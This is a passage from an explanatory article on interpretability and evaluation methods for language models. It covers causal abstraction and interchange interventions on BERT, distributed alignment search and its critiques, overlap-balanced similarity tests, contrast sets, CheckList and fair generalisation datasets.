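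A single success could still have another cause. BERT might answer "neutral" just because trees and dogs are unrelated. But the algorithm also predicts when a swap should change nothing. If the source went from *instruments* to *violins*, its relation would match the base's, and the answer should remain "entailment" although trees and violins are unrelated too. The test therefore requires the following to hold for every pair of examples i and j in a set:

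BERT's answer to i with j's vector = the algorithm's answer to i with j's relation

Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation (the two nouns and the classification marker, in each of twelve layers). Probes found the relation in 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow the search. After trial swaps, the researchers chose the hypothesis's noun in the third layer and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for groups of examples in which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted effect.

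The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each swap had a random effect, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. This baseline is rather easy to beat, though, because similar sentences probably respond to swaps in similar ways.

The paper's title includes the word "partially" because the result covers only four groups of examples, which total 245 examples, or 9 percent of MoNLI. The largest group involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. Within each group, BERT's answers change as they would if this vector stored the relation. BERT may also follow the algorithm on other examples, since the search for groups was not exhaustive and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences.

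### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this experiment into a general method. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's intermediate results to parts of the network's hidden state so that corresponding swaps always have the same effect in both.

A network that adds three numbers might add the first two, then the third. Under this algorithm, copying the intermediate sum from the input (4, 5, 6) into the computation for (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12. If copying one of the network's hidden vectors in the same way also makes it output 12, and the match holds for all other inputs, that vector plays the role of the intermediate sum.

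Geiger and colleagues applied the method to inference pairs that combine negation, adjectives, adverbs and words like *every*. For example, the premise *every baker eats no bread* contradicts *no angry baker eats no bread*. BERT scored 88.5 percent on a difficult test set, and a recurrent network scored 46.3 percent. The reference algorithm works up a tree, comparing words, then phrases, then sentences. For nearly every step, they found a substantial group of examples on which swaps in BERT matched the algorithm. The groups were much smaller for the recurrent network. But they tested each step separately, so the result doesn't show that BERT carries out the whole sequence.

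Probes detected the relation between the sentences' objects in nearly every place examined, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few of those places.

Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, including information unrelated to the hypothesis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap, and applied it to a BERT fine-tuned on MoNLI. If the columns of a matrix B are the learned directions, the new hidden state is

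h_new = h_base + B Bᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts B and leaves the network alone. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Other researchers change the input sentences instead. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) measures how strongly predictions respond to changes in the relation between words and to changes in context, such as negation, that can reverse that relation. It finds that models rely too much on the words and respond unreliably to the context, much like the BERT model that ignored *not*.

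### Negation in a 2026 language model

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, applied distributed alignment search to two generative models without fine-tuning them. Given a statement such as *John did not visit PlaceA*, the model has to judge whether the claim *John visited PlaceA* is true, false or unknown. The proposed algorithm multiplies two values:

r = m · ρ

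Here m is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. ρ is 1 if both are affirmative or both are negative, and −1 if one is affirmative and the other negative. A result of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "unknown".

In Qwen3-8B, swapping 64 learned directions gave the predicted answer at least 99.9 percent of the time for ρ and at least 90.7 percent for m, for every type of swap. The directions for ρ, learned from sentences with *did not*, also worked for *never* and *failed to*. In more than 90 percent of 620 MultiNLI examples, swapping ρ kept or reversed the model's preference between "true" and "false" as predicted.

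It is less certain that these directions represent agreement between the two sentences. When the source's statement and claim described different events, copying a ρ equal to the base's should not have changed the answer, but the answer stayed the same in only 11 percent of cases. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that, for matching events, ρ cannot be distinguished from the decision between "true" and "false". The algorithm is also incomplete. Given the statement *No one visited PlaceA* and the claim that John did, it answers "unknown", but the right answer is "false".

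### States the model never meets

A swapped state may be one that no real sentence produces, so the model's reaction to it may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues measured such departures for three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

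Swapped states can depart from natural ones without invalidating the methods. A departure v from a natural state h is harmless to the next computation if the following weights W ignore it, so that W(h + v) = Wh. It becomes a problem if it activates a pathway that normally stays inactive, because the output can then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason. A first remedy is to add a training term that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without lowering the method's accuracy.

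In the MoNLI experiment, each copied vector came from a real sentence, but a vector for *dogs* next to one for *trees* may still be a combination that never occurs when BERT runs normally.

### Any algorithm, any network

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to decide what to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map doesn't have to be linear, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the hidden state and construct a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The match then results from the map's own computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

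In practice, even a network that can't do the task can produce the match. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which Kristi gives something to Juana and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, swaps succeeded 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but know of no principled reason to assume that networks store information linearly. The MoNLI experiment of 2020 avoids the objection because it copied whole vectors and trained no map, although the researchers chose where to copy the vectors and how to group the examples after seeing results.

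Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes the method useless. In their view, a perfect match shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, an explanation of how a child judges whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way should also work when arrows replace the pictures. The flexible maps failed a test of this sort, because the match broke down when Sutter and colleagues tried names that were not in the map's training data.

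Linear maps have since proved vulnerable too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model appear to follow an absurd rule that it does not use, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in *The woman next to the counter are*. One direction in the model's hidden states separates men from women, another influences whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two. Swapping values along the joined direction then changes the verb as the rule predicts. The maps that did this reliably were slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use, but the paper proves that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

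Erasure can help check for such false matches. In Llama 3.1, the same method found a direction that seemed to carry the one in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly relied on them to add. Doan and colleagues ran a similar check on Qwen by replacing the values along their learned directions with values from random examples. For ρ, this lowered accuracy by about 60 points more than doing the same to random directions, so Qwen does depend on the learned directions, whether they represent agreement between the sentences or the decision itself.

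## How can a test separate composition from shortcuts?

An intervention on hidden states tests one particular algorithm, which researchers have to specify in advance. Before using a test based only on a model's answers, they also need to write down the intended rule and the shortcuts that could imitate it. Otherwise, a high score may come from a shortcut, and even a score of zero can mislead.

Suppose a test asks whether a second sentence means the same as *The lawyer phoned the doctor*. The intended rule checks who phoned whom. One rival rule answers "same" if the sentences share many words. Another answers "same" if the two people appear in the same order, which takes some vocabulary (an attorney is a lawyer) but no grammar. These are the three rules' predictions for four candidate sentences:

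| Second sentence | Intended rule | Shared words | Order of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The doctor was phoned by the lawyer.* | same | same | different |
| *The lawyer was phoned by the doctor.* | different | same | same |
| *The attorney rang the physician.* | same | different | same |
| *The physician rang the attorney.* | different | different | different |

Each shortcut gets two of the four right. The most useful item is *The lawyer was phoned by the doctor*, because both shortcuts get it wrong. All three rules give the same answer for the last sentence, so it can't distinguish them by itself. But without it, every sentence with few shared words would have the label "same".

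A model could also combine the shortcuts, answering "same" whenever either one gives that answer, and get three of the four items right. It is therefore better to give credit only when a model gets all four right. The combined shortcut never does, and random guessing does once in 16 tries on average.

Test items reveal little when the rival explanations predict the same answer. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine language models, including BERT, with 100 people who chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. Clear differences appeared on pairs selected because two models disagreed. For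 example, BERT gave *The extra a is the correct Sanskrit pronunciation* a higher probability than *Grow up and quit whining about minor inconveniences*, but all ten people who saw that pair chose the second sentence. These judgements concern how likely a sentence is rather than what it means, but tests of meaning can select items by disagreement in the same way.

### How a lopsided set of pairs produces a score of zero

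The original sentence has four distinct words: *the*, *lawyer*, *phoned* and *doctor*. Both passive sentences contain these four plus *was* and *by*, so their Jaccard overlap with the original is 4/6 = 0.67. Each of the two sentences about the attorney shares only *the* with the original, out of seven distinct words across the pair, so its overlap is 1/7 = 0.14.

A similarity measure that only counts shared words therefore gives the two passive sentences the same score, although only one means the same as the original. A tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for the two sentences with low overlap.

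Now suppose a researcher collects only the pairs that come to mind most easily, using a small edit to change the meaning and rewording the whole sentence to keep it. The opposite is then *The lawyer was phoned by the doctor*, and the paraphrase is *The attorney rang the physician*. The opposite gets a higher word-counting score than the paraphrase, 0.67 against 0.14, so the AUROC is 0. With the other two sentences, the AUROC would be 1.

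This design can also give a failing score to an encoder that is sensitive to meaning. Suppose the encoder's cosine similarities for the four sentences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, in the table's order. At each level of overlap, the sentence with the same meaning scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. In the lopsided set, the paraphrase scores 0.70 and the opposite scores 0.90, so the AUROC is 0.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this confound in tests of real encoders. In those texts, a natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original and a full restatement only about 0.06. Frias then wrote a balanced set of 80 pairs, in which each of 20 short texts has a close and a distant restatement as well as a close and a distant opposite. Nine encoder configurations, tested on two tasks, gave 18 results:

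| Pairs compared | AUROC of cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Close opposites against distant restatements | exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, never above 0.04 |
| Opposites against restatements with similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 |

Most of the encoders that seemed to get meaning backwards did better than chance once overlap was equal. Frias had also found that reversals moved an embedding less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons, and at first treated this as a main finding. When overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

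All 80 pairs come from one author's project, a single annotator labelled them, and each task has only ten pairs of each kind. Most of the individual results, each for one encoder at one level of overlap, are compatible with chance, so the range from 0.440 to 0.815 is rough. The zeros are easier to trust because they follow from arithmetic for any score that depends mainly on wording.

The lopsided comparison, like the freely worded triplets in Sentence Smith, measures whether wording outweighs meaning. This is useful to anyone whose real texts resemble the test sentences, but the comparison can't show that an encoder's vectors don't encode meaning.

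### Removing the other cues

A model can also guess the answer from sentence length or plausibility. The example controls for both, since the two sentences at each level of overlap have the same number of words and, as in HANS, swapping the two people leaves the sentence just as plausible. The low-overlap sentences also require knowing that *rang* can mean *phoned*. Changing one word at a time, as in *The attorney phoned the doctor*, shows whether a model fails because it doesn't know the vocabulary or because it confuses the roles.

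To remove cues within a single sentence, the researcher can add a second original, *The doctor phoned the lawyer*, and pair it with the same four sentences, which reverses every label. Each of the four sentences then appears once with the label "same" and once with "different", so a classifier that sees only that sentence scores 50 percent at best. So does a classifier that sees only the original, or one that sees only which words occur in each sentence, because the two originals contain the same words. Niven and Kao balanced the argument test in a similar way.

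Large test sets are rarely this tidy, so researchers should still train a word-only baseline and a baseline for each sentence alone. They may also need baselines for cues that neither can detect, such as the swapping distance that Yu and Ettinger found in PAWS.

A dataset can contain cues even if a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code letter to each sentence of an SNLI pair. For example, an A in the premise and a B in the hypothesis meant entailment, while an A and an F meant contradiction. No single letter predicted the label, so a baseline that reads only one sentence can't use the code, but a model that reads both can solve the dataset from the letters without understanding either sentence.

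Real data contain milder versions of this. A BERT trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 70.1 percent. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the items it had missed. For the hypothesis *The young boy is crying*, that noun was *camera*, which helps because people in SNLI captions tend to smile at cameras, and smiling contradicts crying.

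A successful baseline doesn't show that a model uses the cue. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the cue and keeping everything relevant to the answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves a cue but keeps the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

### A matched test on current models

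In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) applied several of these controls to current encoders and language models. The test used PAWS pairs selected to give paraphrases and non-paraphrases nearly the same word overlap, so overlap alone had an AUROC of roughly 0.5.

Typical embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.65 by cosine similarity, and the best of 19 reached 0.70. When a language model processed both sentences together, a linear probe on its hidden state scored 0.90 to 0.96 for most of the recent models and 0.92 for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing the second sentence with a random one lowered the score to about 0.5, so the probe was using the relation between the two sentences, not just the format of the input.

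Reading both sentences together isn't enough, though. Two cross-encoders trained to rank search results scored only 0.55 to 0.56, while one from another family scored 0.94. The scoring task a model was trained on evidently matters as well as its design.

Deng concludes that sameness of meaning is computed when a model reads the pair and is not a property of separate embeddings. One of the arguments for this is weaker than it looks. A linear probe that received both separate vectors, u and v, stayed near chance, but such a probe can only compute

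score = a · u + b · v + c

This probe adds a score for one sentence to a score for the other. On the eight mirrored pairs about lawyers and doctors, any such sum has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each level of overlap, even if the vectors perfectly encode who phoned whom. A probe given the products and differences of the two vectors can measure whether they match, so its scores of about 0.51 to 0.64 are better evidence of what the vectors contain. More flexible readouts trained on 49,000 pairs reached 0.68 to 0.87, so the separate encodings contain part of the distinction, in a form that is hard to extract.

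PAWS may also still contain the cue about how far words move, so Deng repeated the test on Quora questions, pairing each one once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate of similar overlap. The joint reading scored 0.80 to 0.83 and cosine scored 0.58 to 0.62. These pairs weren't made by swapping words, so the gap between the designs doesn't depend on that cue. Fine-tuning embedding models on PAWS raised their PAWS scores to 0.87–0.93 but lowered their scores on overlap-matched Quora pairs from above 0.81 to 0.69–0.74, apparently because they had learned something specific to PAWS.

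### People, training runs and authors

Human answers show whether an item has a clear solution. Some readers may not accept that *The attorney rang the physician* means the same as the original, because *rang* is British and not every lawyer is an attorney. Asking people to choose between two sentences avoids differences in how they use rating scales. Golan and colleagues also calculated a noise ceiling, which is how well the other participants' answers predict one person's. If people agree with each other only 85 percent of the time, a model that agrees with them 85 percent of the time is already near the ceiling.

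Since the 100 copies of BERT differed so much on HANS, the test should also cover several training runs and report how much their scores vary. If the model trains on items similar to those in the test, the training data must exclude every template used in the test. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the model recognises the templates.

A model's score can also depend on who wrote the test items. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, BERT could often tell which of the most productive workers had written a question. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, BERT's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by workers whose writing was not in the training data than on a random sample of the same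 size.

All five groups of workers showed a drop, but the largest came from a group that wrote fewer than 50 questions, so its exact size is unreliable. The drops may also reflect some workers writing harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a productive worker's questions into the training data, and accuracy on the rest of that worker's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because many more people wrote that dataset. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items.

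### Contrast sets

Writing a balanced test from scratch takes time, and its sentences may look nothing like those the model will meet in use. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from existing test items instead. Experts make a small edit to an item that usually changes the correct answer. If x is the original and d measures how different two inputs are, a contrast set is a sample from

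{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label of the edited input x′. In practice, the experts judge what counts as a small difference. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right.

For a test of grammatical analysis, *They demanded talks with local US commanders* became *They demanded talks with great urgency*. The phrase with *with* belongs to *talks* in one sentence and to *demanded* in the other. These are some of the results, in percent:

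| Task and model | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (BERT) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (RoBERTa) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (RoBERTa) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| What a phrase attaches to (a parser) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People did about equally well on the original and edited items for the first two tasks, so the edits hadn't just made the items harder. The last column isn't comparable between rows because each yes-or-no set has nearly five edited items, while each film review has only one.

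An edit leaves most of the original wording in place, so a model that relies on that wording gives its old answer, which is now wrong. But the new words can also be shortcuts. In one film review, the edit changes the gags from *copious* to *hilarious* and the premise from *promising* to *perfect*. A program that counts positive words could label both versions correctly. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal that a model follows a wrong rule but can't confirm that it follows the right one, since nobody can label every sentence close to the original.

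They also advise against choosing edits based on where a model fails, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. This partly conflicts with selecting items on which models disagree. A reasonable compromise is to derive the disagreements from written rules, as in the table about the lawyer, before running any model.

Contrast sets are still useful for separating models with similar accuracy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether systems can tell misogynistic posts in mixed Hindi and English from posts that quote or condemn such language. Simple classifiers reached accuracies of up to 93 percent, but none was consistent on more than 82 percent of the contrast pairs. A strong language model with a suitable prompt reached the ceiling.

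### CheckList

Edits to existing items test only what those items happen to contain. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, borrow a method from software testing to cover more ground. The tester draws up a table with abilities, such as negation or telling who did what, as rows and three types of test as columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses many simple sentences with known answers, usually generated from a template.
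- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a customer's complaint.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. Adding *You are lame* to a message shouldn't make it more positive.

A test can detect more shortcuts if it combines invariance edits, which preserve the right answer, with contrast edits, which change it. A model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, while a model that changes its answer after any edit can pass a contrast set.

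Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on Quora Question Pairs, where both were about 91 percent accurate. Two of the tests resemble the passive sentences about the lawyer:

| Pair of questions | Duplicates? | BERT's errors | RoBERTa's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Anna love Benjamin?* / *Is Benjamin loved by Anna?* | yes | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| *Does Danielle support Alyssa?* / *Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?* | no | 97.4 | 100 |

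A model that only counts shared words would label both pairs as duplicates and make errors only in the second row. The nearly 100 percent error rates in both rows instead match the rule about the order of the people. But RoBERTa also labeled *Is Sean hurting Ethan?* and *Is Ethan hurting Sean?* as duplicates every time, although the order rule would give the right answer for that pair. So neither shortcut fully describes the model, and this would have been easy to miss with only one of these tests.

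The method is also quick to learn. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those given the list of abilities and the templates each found about six serious errors in a BERT model, while those given neither found about two.

CheckList can only detect problems that somebody thinks to test for, and passing a test of simple sentences is weak evidence that a model can handle complicated ones. Because CheckList treats the model as a black box, it also can't show where an error comes from.

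### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a new test because it can't do what the test requires, or just because its training data never required it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) separates these explanations by training the model a little further on examples like those in the new test, then measuring its accuracy on both the new and the original test.

If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked examples like the new ones. If neither score changes, the weakness is more likely in the model. If the original score falls, that suggests the new examples somehow conflict with the old ones.

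All three occurred when they applied the method to the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. After training on 100 examples, the recurrent network ESIM recovered more than 90 percent of its lost accuracy on the tests that add *and true is true* or *and false is not true*. Misspelt words remained a problem even after more training. On the test about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI dropped substantially.

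Inoculation revealed a shortcut in the stress test itself. ESIM had not learned arithmetic from 100 examples. In 35 percent of the number items, the hypothesis contains *more than* or *less than*, and 95 percent of those items are labeled "neutral". Three rules like this are enough to label over 80 percent of the test correctly.

Pretrained models can also improve on new data while getting worse on old data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples from a table-reasoning task. The model's accuracy rose on difficult altered items but fell on the original test sets.

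Inoculation can show that a model is able to learn to pass a test, but the model may pass by learning a new shortcut. A network that Naik and colleagues retrained on one added phrase apparently did this. A better version would inoculate the model with some constructions and test it on others. An unchanged score isn't conclusive either, because more examples or longer training might have helped.

### Fair generalisation

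Holding out constructions raises a further problem, since the remaining examples may not contain enough information to learn the rule. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, define when a test of this kind is fair. They describe the intended rule as a tree in which each node applies a function to the results from the nodes below. Training data are fair if a simple learner that knows the tree can learn the rule perfectly from them. This condition guarantees it:

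for every function f in the tree and every input i that f can receive, some training example has f operating on i

Their smallest example has eight logical formulas, and these four are enough for training:

| Formula | Value of the right-hand side | Input to "implies" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true implies false | false | (true, false) | false |
| true implies not false | true | (true, true) | true |
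| false implies not true | false | (false, false) | true |
| false implies true | true | (false, true) | true |

The training formulas include *not* with both truth values and *implies* with all four combinations. A learner that works step by step can therefore evaluate *true implies not true*, even though that formula was not in the training data. It evaluates *not true* as false, which leaves *true implies false*, and it learned in training that this is false.

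A fair version of the lawyer test could train the model on passive sentences with *phoned*, some keeping the roles and some reversing them, and on active sentences showing that *rang* means the same as *phoned*. It could then test the model on *The physician was rung by the attorney*, provided the training data also link *rung* to *rang*. By this standard, it was unfair to expect BERT to recognise non-entailed passives when the added HANS data contained only entailed ones, unless pretraining had already taught it the difference.

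Geiger and colleagues then built a fair but difficult NLI dataset from sentences with words like *every*, *no* and *not*. They trained six networks from scratch on 500,000 sentence pairs, with labels for the relations between phrases as well as between whole sentences. Guessing would score 33 percent. Averaged word vectors scored 54 percent, and a recurrent encoder that reads each sentence separately scored 53 percent, although it got 98 percent of its training pairs right. Two networks that combine the sentences phrase by phrase scored 80 and 90 percent.

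Other networks succeeded with the same data, so the data can't be the whole reason the separate encoders failed. This is stronger evidence of a design weakness than an unchanged score after inoculation. However, the successful networks had an advantage because their designers had built in which phrases in the two sentences correspond.

Without the labels for phrases, the task is unfair by the definition, and all six networks failed the difficult test. Ordinary NLI training provides no such labels. The study also included no transformer. The fairness condition is hard to check for a pretrained model, because it may have already learned some of the functions from billions of words of training text. A fair training set can still contain shortcuts, so it needs the same baselines as any other.

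### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A dataset contains a shortcut. | A classifier that sees only the words, only one sentence or only some other cue beats the most common label. |
| A model uses that shortcut. | Its answers follow the cue when an edit changes the cue and leaves the correct answer alone. |
| An encoder's vectors record who did what. | A probe that can express the distinction succeeds on new words and constructions, and beats word-only and control baselines. |
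| Similarity scores follow meaning. | Same-meaning pairs rank above different-meaning pairs at each level of overlap, for several kinds of change. |
| A model has learned a construction such as the passive. | It gets whole sets of mirrored items right, with templates and authors absent from its training data, in several training runs. |
| The training data caused a failure. | A few new examples repair it, the original score holds, and the repair carries over to other constructions. |
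| A design can't learn a rule from certain data. | It fails in several runs and sizes on a fair training set from which another learner succeeds. |
| One design handles meaning better than another. | The difference exceeds the spread between pretraining and fine-tuning runs of each. |
| A model composes meaning step by step. | Interchange interventions on the intermediate results change its answers as the algorithm predicts, including on new inputs. |
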